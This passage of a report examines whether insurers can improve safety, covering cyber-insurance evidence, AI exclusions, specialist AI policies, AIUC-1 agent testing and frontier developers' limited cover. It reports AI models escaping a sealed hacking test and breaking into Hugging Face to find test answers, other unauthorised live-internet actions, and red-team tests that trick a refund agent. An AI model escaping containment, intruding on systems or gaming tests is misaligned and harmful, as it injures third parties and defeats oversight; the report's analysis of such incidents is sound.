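Both claims could be true. As with the factory mutuals' sprinklers, a condition of cover can work even if the premium barely reflects the risk. Ning's results fit this explanation, since firms' questionnaire scores did help to predict which firms obtained cover in 2021 and 2022. A firm without multi-factor authentication therefore had a reason to install it, though it also had a reason to overstate its security on the questionnaire. Schwarcz and Wolff concentrate on prices and may underrate the effect of refusing cover.

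Surveys suggest that firms have invested in security to qualify for insurance. In 2024 the security company Sophos reported that 76% of the companies it surveyed had spent more on security to apply for insurance. Another security company, Delinea, found that 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both companies profit from such spending, and a purchase does not show that the product worked.

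Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard after the 2010s. But in January 2021, the US government's cybersecurity agency found that victims of recent attacks on cloud services had often failed to enforce it. Talesh cites that finding in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, having studied the industry through interviews, observation and its own documents. He considers insurers' security services largely symbolic because they reassure customers without improving security much.

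Some of those services do offer practical help, however. In March 2024 insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software and told them how to install the fix, much as a boiler inspector might find a weak plate before it bursts. But the services only work if customers use them, and in one survey nearly a third did not know whether their policy included free security services.

### Did claims fall?

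Figures on claims conflict. Currat and colleagues, using data from the insurer Chubb, report that claims have become steadier or less frequent in some parts of the market, and they mainly credit better security among insured firms. But the average claim from large companies has become more expensive. Nationwide figures from American regulators are less encouraging. NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) counts nearly 50,000 claims in 2024, almost 40% more than the year before. The number of policies hardly changed, so claims rose from about 8 per 1,000 policies to about 11.

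An individual insurer's claims can also fall because it rejects badly protected firms, as British boiler insurers dropped bad boilers. Profits are not a reliable test either. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays out $70 million in claims has a loss ratio of 70%. If it doubles its prices and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 35% without any improvement in security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Soft Market, Hard Choices* reports that premiums rose by 50% to 100% in 2021 and 2022, so higher profits soon afterwards would be weak evidence of better security.

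Prices later fell. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* found in 2026 that most insurers had still maintained their underwriting results, though pressure was growing. This is somewhat better evidence that customers had become safer. But insurers may have had room to cut prices because they had raised them too far after the ransomware losses.

The case for insurance is stronger once an attack has begun. An insurer can supply investigators quickly, and Woods and colleagues found that it typically negotiates a 30% discount on the investigators' fees. Practitioners told the researchers that companies respond better in a crisis if they have agreed contracts and have worked together before. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, a theoretical analysis, concludes that insurance usually weakens a firm's efforts to prevent a breach but strengthens its efforts to limit the damage.

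### Did ransom payments encourage attacks?

Critics say insurers make ransomware more profitable, much as kidnap insurance may encourage kidnappers. The effect depends partly on what the policy covers. Suppose a firm would lose $3 million in income by refusing to pay. Without insurance, it would pay up to $3 million if it had the money. If its policy covered only the ransom, the firm would want the insurer to pay almost any amount within the policy's limit. If the policy covered only the lost income, the firm could refuse to pay and lose little.

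Many policies cover both ransoms and the cost of restoring systems, so the insurer has an incentive to choose whichever is cheaper. The insurer may have more money than the victim, which allows criminals to demand more from a small firm. Paying a ransom also finances attacks on other people, and the insurer bears only part of the resulting losses.

There is little evidence that insurance has driven the growth of ransomware. Among American clients of the insurance broker Aon, the average ransom payment fell 77% in 2024, which NAIC attributes to better security and negotiation. The insurer Coalition reports that a record 86% of affected businesses refused to pay in 2025. These figures suggest that insurance does not lead most victims to pay, but they do not compare insured firms with similar uninsured ones. Currat and colleagues cite Coalition's figure but also state that payment rates are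 increasing, so the trend is uncertain. Victims still paid about $820 million in traceable cryptocurrency in 2025.

### Falling prices and AI-assisted attacks

Competition returned once the ransomware losses eased. PYMNTS's *Insurer Beazley Steps Back From Cyber Market as Attacks Surge* reports that prices had been falling since early 2024 as insurers competed for a limited number of customers. Beazley, one of the largest cyber-insurers, cut back its American business in 2025 because it thought prices were too low for the growing number of claims. Its rivals Chubb and AIG maintained or expanded theirs.

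The American market grew again in 2025, but mainly by adding customers. The rating agency Fitch estimates that total premiums rose by nearly 11% and the number of policies by about 34% (*Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks*, 2026). The average premium therefore fell by about 17%, although some of the new customers may have been small firms that needed less cover.

Attacks then increased sharply in 2026 as criminals began to use AI agents, systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Reuters' *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* reports that clients of the insurance broker Marsh suffered 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. Marsh's head of cyber insurance for the United States and Canada said that AI played a part in a significant number of them.

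The attackers often exploited old weaknesses that insurers have asked about for years, such as missing software updates and poor control over who can log in. Marsh arranges insurance, so many of the victims presumably had cover, and insurers' questionnaires had evidently not removed the weaknesses.

By late 2026 insurers had responded more clearly in policy wording than in prices. In August, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* described reviews at MSIG, QBE and Beazley. A typical policy is written on the assumption that somebody broke in, but an AI agent with a company's permission to repair its network might expose private data without any intruder or stolen password. Insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policies applied to such cases, while some were considering exclusions for AI losses.

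Underwriters are also starting to ask what a customer's AI agents can reach and what safeguards limit them. The risk-modelling company CyberCube argues that a fixed checklist is inadequate for this and that insurers should also examine how quickly a firm can recover (Crowdfund Insider, *Cyber Insurers Face Fundamental Shift as AI Transforms Threat Landscape*). Prices were still falling steeply in early 2026. An insurance specialist quoted by S&P Global that July expected insurers to raise them if claims kept rising, based on each customer's own risk. That would improve on the broad pricing that Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

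### Problems that other technologies might share

Cyber risk is unusual because it involves criminals, who look for another way in when firms close the first. Boilers, by contrast, did not start failing in new ways once inspectors had learned to look for corrosion. Unlike insurance against ordinary accidents, cyber-insurance can also put money in the hands of people who cause the harm on purpose, when it covers ransom payments.

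Several of the other difficulties could arise with any technology that changes quickly. Records of past losses go out of date, and an insurer may be unable to judge a complicated system without experts and without access that its customers are reluctant to give. Competition makes it harder for insurers to insist on that access, especially in a growing market where they want new customers.

Dependence on shared suppliers is another problem, and it can cause losses even without an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world. Insurers usually use caps and exclusions to protect themselves against losses that hit many customers at once.

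Secrecy after an accident stems more from lawsuits than from the technology, and the law could reduce it. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigators' reports confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring victims to disclose specific technical evidence about the attack. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the government. Ten years earlier, officials had hoped insurers would collect such data.

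Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to face most of these difficulties with AI. They make an exception for accidents that are frequent and hard to hide, such as crashes of self-driving cars, because insurers could count them and learn which cars are safer.

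## What are insurers doing about AI now?

By late 2026 many American insurers had permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and a few were selling small amounts of new cover for it. A business that uses AI may already have cover for AI accidents without knowing it, and could lose that cover at its next renewal. The companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, want far more cover than anyone will sell them.

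### Cover that insurers never priced

Insurers wrote most business policies before their customers used much AI, so the policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it. The industry calls this silent cover. Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure him. The shop's general liability policy covers accidental injuries to outsiders and does not mention chatbots. The insurer may well have to pay, even though it never asked about the chatbot or charged extra for it.

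The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in Hindustan Times. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues give the same figure for AI agents in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The two estimates are probably not independent, because Aon's Kevin Kalinich co-wrote the report. Aon arranges insurance and AIUC sells it, so both would gain if businesses bought dedicated AI policies. Some people in the industry think the warnings are overstated for this reason, Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

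Silent cover makes disputes likely. An article in the National Law Review explains that an insurer might deny that harm from an AI system counts as an accident, or that relying on an AI's answer counts as a professional service. American courts will probably have to settle such questions soon. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports more than 700 lawsuits over generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) between 2020 and 2025. The count comes from a study co-produced by Testudo, which sells insurance against such lawsuits.

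### Exclusions

Verisk, whose standard wording most American insurers use, published three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Each applies to harm arising from generative AI.

| Form | What it removes from cover |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
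| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a firm's products or completed work |

If the hardware shop's insurer had added CG 40 47, the shop would have to compensate the injured customer itself. With CG 40 48, it would still have cover for the injury, but not for a claim that its chatbot had defamed a competitor. Some insurers have drafted broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and CSIS notes that under this wording a plaintiff's allegation alone might be enough to remove cover.

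Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. If the two counts cover roughly the same filings, insurers averaged about 40 each, or nearly one per state. The filings allow insurers to use an exclusion, but many may not have done so yet. AIG, for example, adopts Verisk's forms automatically but told regulators it had no plans to apply the AI exclusion. Bloomberg Law says the use of AI exclusions has been limited so far.

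The CSIS paper also reproduces a table that makes the gaps in coverage look larger than they are. The table compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations, or 80%, as excluded. But a business needs only one of its policies to pay for a loss, and employment insurance isn't meant to cover a broken machine. If exactly one policy fully covered each risk, 98 of the 112 combinations would still be exclusions.

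In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to the trend of excluding AI from policies. Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that this would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer excluded AI. Marsh has reason to want broad cover, both because it represents the buyers of insurance and because it makes money by arranging it. Its threat gives insurers some reason to keep covering AI, since an insurer that Marsh's clients avoid could lose a lot of business.

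An exclusion can still make a business more careful, because the business then pays for its own AI accidents. But an insurer that excludes AI has no financial reason to learn how its customers use it or to help them use it more safely.

### New policies and their limits

A few insurers have taken the opposite approach. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold cover for AI errors since 2018. It agrees on a performance target with the customer and pays if the system falls short. Suppose the target for a tool that screens mortgage applications is to make mistakes in no more than 2% of cases. If it makes mistakes in 5%, the policy pays for the resulting losses up to its limit. Munich Re has to test the tool before it can set a sensible target, so the policy requires an inspection, much as boiler insurance did.

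Armilla sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policies cover problems such as false answers and poor performance, and Armilla requires regular assessments of a model's quality. Testudo began selling cover in January 2026 to businesses that use generative AI, mainly for the cost of lawsuits, such as those over copyright or injuries. AIUC insures AI agents and sets its own safety standard for them.

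Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover, and Munich Re and AIUC each offer up to $50 million. CSIS gives the same range for the upper limits of specialist AI policies generally. That may be plenty for a medium-sized firm with a faulty chatbot, but the policy wording can leave gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could apply to almost any product built on a modern language model.

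Outsiders can't easily tell what these policies would pay for. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It counted a threat as covered if the insurer's public materials named it, and warns that the actual contracts may cover less. It found that insurers were specialising. For example, Munich Re emphasised declining performance and Coalition emphasised deepfakes.

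### How AIUC tests an agent

AIUC has published AIUC-1, the most detailed safety standard from any of these insurers. The company has close ties to AI developers and safety researchers. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and that another founder was chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says that Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, invested in AIUC.

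AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, which audits companies against the standard. The customer first decides which agent to certify. AIUC looks for missing safeguards, helps the customer add them, and then tests whether realistic attacks make the agent leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. Finally, an outside auditor checks the customer's policies and records. AIUC repeats its technical tests every three months.

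In July 2026, AIUC wrote to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that advises financial regulators. Its letter, *Response to Consultation*, illustrates the standard with an agent that can issue refunds. Suppose a shop wants its agent to refund up to $100. The standard calls for software that limits the agent to approved tools, caps its transactions and records what it does. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional. A tester might then pose as a customer and insist that a manager has already approved a $5,000 refund. Payment software that enforces the cap will block the refund even if the agent tries to issue it. If the cap is only an instruction to the agent, the tester may get the money, and the shop then has to fix the problem.

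In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained a policy through this process. AiNews reports that certification required more than 5,000 simulated attacks. That is a serious test, but an agent could pass it perfectly and still fail many times in use. An agent that fails once in 2,000 attempts has about an 8% chance of passing all 5,000 tests. If it then handled a million similar conversations, it would fail about 500 times. The real number might be lower, because ordinary customers are not trying to fool the agent, or higher, if attackers invent tricks that the testers did not try.

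The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser is more worried about incentives. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he notes that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, while the customer chooses its own auditor. He compares this to credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused accidents. This is a reasonable answer, but its strength depends on how much of each claim AIUC would pay, rather than its backers at Lloyd's.

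There appears to be no published evidence that certification reduces incidents, which is unsurprising because AIUC launched only in July 2025. If one uncertified agent in 50 caused an insurance claim each year and certification halved that rate, 100 uncertified agents would produce about two claims a year and 100 certified agents about one, a difference that could easily be chance. The better argument for AIUC-1 is that some of its safeguards, such as a hard limit on refunds, obviously prevent certain losses.

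The standard is much less demanding about catastrophes. It calls for companies to "implement or document" safeguards against the use of their systems for chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. Each certificate also covers a particular agent in a particular setting, so a certificate for a customer-service agent provides little information about how the underlying model's developer trains or contains the model.

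### How much cover can frontier developers get?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had obtained about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits* attributes the figure to people who spoke to the Financial Times. OpenAI may have bought more since. Around the same time, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported cover, and was using its own money to help pay for it. American nuclear insurers offer more than $300 million of cover for a single reactor site.

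When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Another National Law Review article quotes Anthropic as saying it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But insurers and brokers agree with Anthropic that cover is in short supply. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anybody sold it.

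Estimates of what developers might owe are much less reliable. The Wall Street Journal cites insurers specialising in AI who put the biggest companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* presents a scenario, not a forecast, in which a severe event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. OpenAI's reported cover would pay for 0.3% of that, though a court might not hold one developer responsible for all of it.

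Insurers are reluctant to offer more mainly because one mistake in a popular model could harm many of their customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Kalinich thought the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not thousands of claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

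OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive can put money aside for future claims, and it may give the company access to reinsurers. But unless a reinsurer takes some of the risk, no outsider has a financial reason to examine the company's safety measures.

Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers have similar terms. A firm that pays $60,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. Developers promise to protect customers against some copyright claims, but for most other losses customers have to rely on their own insurance, which may now exclude AI.

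The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could still influence the people who run AI companies. Leading AI companies have signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls, and Sacks argued that an insurer could sometimes deny directors' and officers' cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under that agreement. Executives would then have a personal reason to act on the report, but they might also discourage staff from writing such reports, much as lawyers have told investigators of cyberattacks not to put their findings in writing.

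### Who pays when an AI agent breaks in?

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an intruder had spent most of four days inside its systems. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. In August Meta disclosed a similar break-in by one of its models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

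These incidents caused little financial damage, but they raise the question of who would pay for a worse one. The table is based on the assumption that both companies in the Hugging Face case had ordinary policies.

| Policy | What it normally covers | Would it pay for the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's cyber policy | Investigating and repairing a break-in | Probably, unless the wording requires a human attacker |
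| OpenAI's technology errors policy | Customers' losses from a faulty product or service | Doubtful, because Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI |
| OpenAI's general liability policy | Injuries and damage to physical property | Unlikely, because the models damaged nothing physical |
| OpenAI's directors' and officers' policy | Lawsuits against executives | Only if somebody sued them over the incident |

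If Hugging Face's insurer paid, it could try to recover the money from OpenAI, and a court might have to decide whether OpenAI had been careless. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models did and for $100 million worth of computing power to help others defend themselves. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper. A liability policy usually pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so it might not cover computing power given voluntarily.

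A business whose own agent goes wrong could have even more trouble with coverage. CSIS cites advice from security executives to check how a policy defines a "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does. Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that agents create losses that do not fit neatly into existing kinds of insurance.

Verisk was drafting exclusions for AI agents before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. The AIUC-1 standard would probably not have prevented the break-in, because it applies to agents that companies deploy, and these models escaped from a developer's internal test.

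### Are insurers doing for AI what they did for cars?

AI insurers have no equivalent of the crash tests run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. AIUC tests agents whose makers apply for a certificate, so the makers of the worst agents can avoid the tests by not applying. Frontier models are also harder to test independently than cars. The institute could buy any car on sale, but Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions leave insurers unable to judge what frontier models can do.

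Insurers also lack shared records of AI losses like the claims data that car insurers pooled. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, insurers admitted that they collected little information about how customers used AI and that their answers rested mostly on opinion. Two ideas for improving the records are still proposals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls for a common industry database and cites the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied old malpractice claims to learn how patients came to harm. AIUC has proposed that financial firms classify accidents and near misses in the same way, so that others can learn from them.

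So far, insurers have mainly asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage. There has also been some lobbying for safety. In a letter to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC asked for independent reviews of high-risk AI systems in finance, and it acknowledged that it would profit from them. Kalinich told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that insurers' standards can act as guardrails. But no large insurer appears to have campaigned for a specific safety requirement on frontier developers the way Allstate campaigned for airbags.

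No insurer appears to have sued to demand a safety standard for frontier AI. State Farm's airbag lawsuit relied on an existing federal safety law. Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier AI, so an insurer that wanted safer models would have no federal standard to defend.

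## Do the conditions that let insurers improve safety hold for frontier AI developers?

Several of the conditions that helped earlier insurers prevent accidents hold for small AI errors, such as a chatbot's false answer, but most fail for the rare disasters that frontier models might cause.

Six conditions affect whether insurers improve safety, judging by boilers, cars, nuclear power and cyber-insurance. Somebody with insurance has to bear the loss, because otherwise no insurer has a reason to prevent it. Losses have to happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. Insurers must also be able to inspect the danger, know of a remedy and recover what they spend on prevention. Finally, the loss has to be small enough for insurers to pay.

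| Condition | Boilers | Cars | Nuclear power | Cyber | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with insurance bears the loss | Yes, though many policies were tiny | Yes, drivers rather than carmakers | Yes, up to about $16 billion | Yes, up to a cap | Partly, mostly businesses that use AI |
| Losses are frequent | Yes | Yes | Only small radiation claims | Yes, but attackers change their methods | Small errors only |
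| Insurers can inspect | Yes, if the owner stops the boiler | Yes, by buying cars and crashing them | Yes | Seldom in practice | Only what developers and users allow |
| A remedy exists | Repairs and lower pressure | Belts, airbags and stronger frames | Partly | Partly | For some small errors |
| Prevention pays the insurer | Yes, customers paid for inspections | Yes, through a shared institute | Yes, through one pool and one mutual | Poorly | Poorly |
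| Insurers can afford the loss | Yes | Yes | The first $500 million | Usually, with exclusions | Small errors only |

Insurers can improve safety even when some of these conditions are missing. Nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from and cover only a small part of the losses from a severe one, yet they inspect and rate reactors. It helped that federal law requires operators to buy insurance, and that a reactor changes little over several decades, so engineers can get to know it. AI developers replace their models much faster, and no federal law requires them to have insurance.

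The insurance industry assesses new risks against the nine criteria of the Berliner framework. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association in which generative AI failed three of the criteria and had trouble meeting five more. CSIS considers the lack of information the most basic problem. An insurer cannot see which models a customer runs, what the customer uses them for, or whether its stated safeguards exist.

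AI is easier to examine than a reactor in one respect. Testers can attack a live model cheaply, as Trout points out, whereas nobody can stage a meltdown. But an insurer cannot find out how a hospital uses a released model by attacking it, nor how well the developer contains a more powerful model still in testing.

Insurers may also pay for an AI loss without recognising it as one. Schwarcz and Wolff note that if a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

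### Which bad incentives could an insurer correct?

In December 2025 Trout published a detailed argument that insurers could make frontier developers safer. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though he says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not pay for it. Not all of his conclusions suit his employer. He sees little reason for the government to intervene in insurance for small and medium-sized accidents, which AIUC and similar start-ups cover, because that market already has buyers and sellers.

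He worries more about rare accidents that hurt strangers, because developers already have a reason to fix errors that drive customers away. One of his examples was a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. About seven months later, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

Trout previously argued that the main problem was judgment-proof developers, which could not pay for the harm they caused. To his surprise, he now finds this less important. He tests whether developers could pay a $20 billion liability, because he thinks no company has more total coverage than that, so insurance could not help with anything larger. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay it, but many start-ups probably could not.

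His figures come from mid-2025, when he valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. He thought a $20 billion liability might bankrupt it, but that it might be able to raise the money if its investors stayed confident. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, which gives it another way to raise capital. This somewhat strengthens his conclusion that other incentives matter more, at least for accidents of that size.

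The race between developers is one of those incentives. Suppose an extra month of testing would halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion accident. The testing would save $5 million on average, but the developer would lose $500 million in sales to competitors. Society might lose very little, because most of those customers would use another company's model. The developer would still skip the tests, even if it paid a fair premium for insurance, because the tests would save it $5 million with or without cover. An insurer can change the decision only by refusing cover until the developer runs the tests. Trout therefore expects insurers to enforce a minimum level of safety, not the ideal level.

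Start-ups that are losing money have another reason to hurry. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which firms that mainly fear running out of money take less care than firms that mainly fear a ruinous lawsuit. Evans and Gilpatric doubted that insurance would help and preferred requiring firms to hold minimum assets. Trout replies that this would push struggling firms closer to bankruptcy, and that insurers can do more than charge premiums.

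Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive but thin, because none of it measures what they spend on preventing catastrophes or what they ought to spend. He cites press reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on the control of future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which 70% wanted the field to give safety research more or much more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected.

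Competition also discourages safety research because rivals can use the results. An insurer that covered every major developer would benefit from a discovery whichever developer applied it, much as car insurers jointly benefited from crash tests. Trout cites a study of Swiss housing insurance as evidence that insurers without competitors invest more in prevention. He concedes that an insurer would not pay for entirely new ways of building AI, because they would not make its customers' existing products safer. Some researchers think safety requires such new methods.

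Developers also share a reputation. Trout fears an "AI Three Mile Island", an accident at one company that would turn the public against all of them. Even well-meaning developers could cause one. If each of ten developers independently had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would release it. An insurer owned by all the developers could give each some influence over the others' decisions.

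But a shared reputation can encourage secrecy as well as safety. Trout recounts that the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the reactor's manufacturer, and when damaging information about both companies began to come out, other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, which they did. An insurer owned by AI developers might face similar pressure to keep an embarrassing accident quiet.

His last main concern is overconfidence. Start-up founders tend to be optimists, and the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers have more experience with disasters. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence.

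But insurers can be overconfident too, especially about dangers they have not considered. Trout finds that they price uncertain risks fairly well once they know their policies cover them. They had not properly priced terrorism before the September 11 attacks. Many business insurers also did not realise how much a pandemic could cost them. An insurer that has never considered a particular way AI could fail will not charge for that risk or ask a developer to prevent it.

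### Why Trout thinks a mandate is necessary

Trout does not expect developers to buy enough cover voluntarily. The overconfident companies that most need an insurer's scrutiny are the least likely to want insurance. Each company would also prefer its competitors to pay for the research and oversight that protect the whole industry.

Insurers have their own reasons to avoid covering frontier AI developers. They can learn about a small new risk by selling cheap policies with low limits and studying the claims, but with a catastrophic risk the first claim might ruin them. Nuclear insurers entered the market only with government help. Insurers lost $32.5 billion from the September 11 attacks, then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often required that cover for loans, so major construction projects stalled until the government intervened.

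Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for about 6% to 10% of the limit each year. Policies against technology errors usually cost between 0.3% and 3% of the limit. At 10%, premiums would cover a full payout once a decade, so the price probably reflects uncertainty more than a forecast of losses. He expects that hardly any insurers would sell cover above $500 million.

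The largest companies could insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), which would have little power to challenge them. Trout therefore wants a law requiring the leading developers to buy cover for specified catastrophes from an independent insurer. He thinks most of the potential benefit will be lost without such a law.

### Would AI insurance repeat the failures of cyber-insurance?

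Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to set premiums by a company's size and industry, as most cyber-insurers do, so spending more on safety would not lower a developer's premium. They also think AI insurers may find it harder than cyber-insurers to build expertise, because a cyber-insurer can concentrate on one kind of policy, while AI losses fall under many kinds, from medical malpractice to product liability.

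Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that insurers would know which safeguards to demand. Experts broadly favour audits, testing and transparency, but have not agreed on much beyond that. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies had no access controls for their AI systems. This figure arguably weakens their case, because insurers could already require access controls. Their doubts are more convincing for a model that deceives its developer or helps somebody make a weapon, because nobody has an equally simple remedy for those problems.

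They conclude that insurers would mostly help AI companies avoid lawsuits, for instance by sending in lawyers after an accident to keep the findings confidential. They would rather have governments require tests, audits and incident reports in advance, though they admit that regulators would struggle with many of the same uncertainties.

Trout replies that every new risk starts without data, and that cyber-insurers have begun to solve their information problem. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on certain protections to require. The evidence for better pricing is weaker than he suggests, since Dingchen Ning found no clear link between outside security scores and premiums.

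His better point is that crude prices can still be useful, as Shavell argued about car insurance premiums that rise with each mile driven. If an insurer charges every developer 1% of its revenue, a careful developer gets no discount, but any developer that doubles its sales pays twice as much. That would discourage companies from deploying risky systems too widely.

Premiums would probably do little to slow a company racing for an enormous market. At the 10% rate in Trout's estimate, $500 million of cover would cost $50 million a year, about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. An insurer would be more likely to slow a developer by refusing to cover a model until the developer fixes it.

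The two sides also disagree about what cyber-insurers' losses show. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber-insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Trout takes this as evidence that cyber-insurers price the risk well overall, and he attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic. But Schwarcz and Wolff say ransomware claims began to surge in 2019, before the pandemic. An insurer can also make steady profits while its customers remain insecure.

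Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated because the market will grow as cyber-insurance did. They could well be right about the supply of ordinary cover. But for most of its history, cyber-insurance did little to improve security even as it grew into a large business, so a thriving AI insurance market would not necessarily make AI safer.

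### What does a victim have to prove?

A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally responsible, so its interest in safety depends on what the courts will hold developers responsible for. Under ordinary American negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Weil wrote in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that the victim usually has to identify a well-established precaution that the developer neglected and that would have prevented the harm.

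Weil compares this to a car accident, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. In the same way, a court would probably ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released such a powerful model. Suppose a developer runs all the usual tests, and a criminal then gets past the model's safeguards and makes it run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

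According to *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, many legal scholars think AI decisions are too opaque for victims to prove carelessness or a defect in most cases. These scholars favour strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American law already applies this rule to people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

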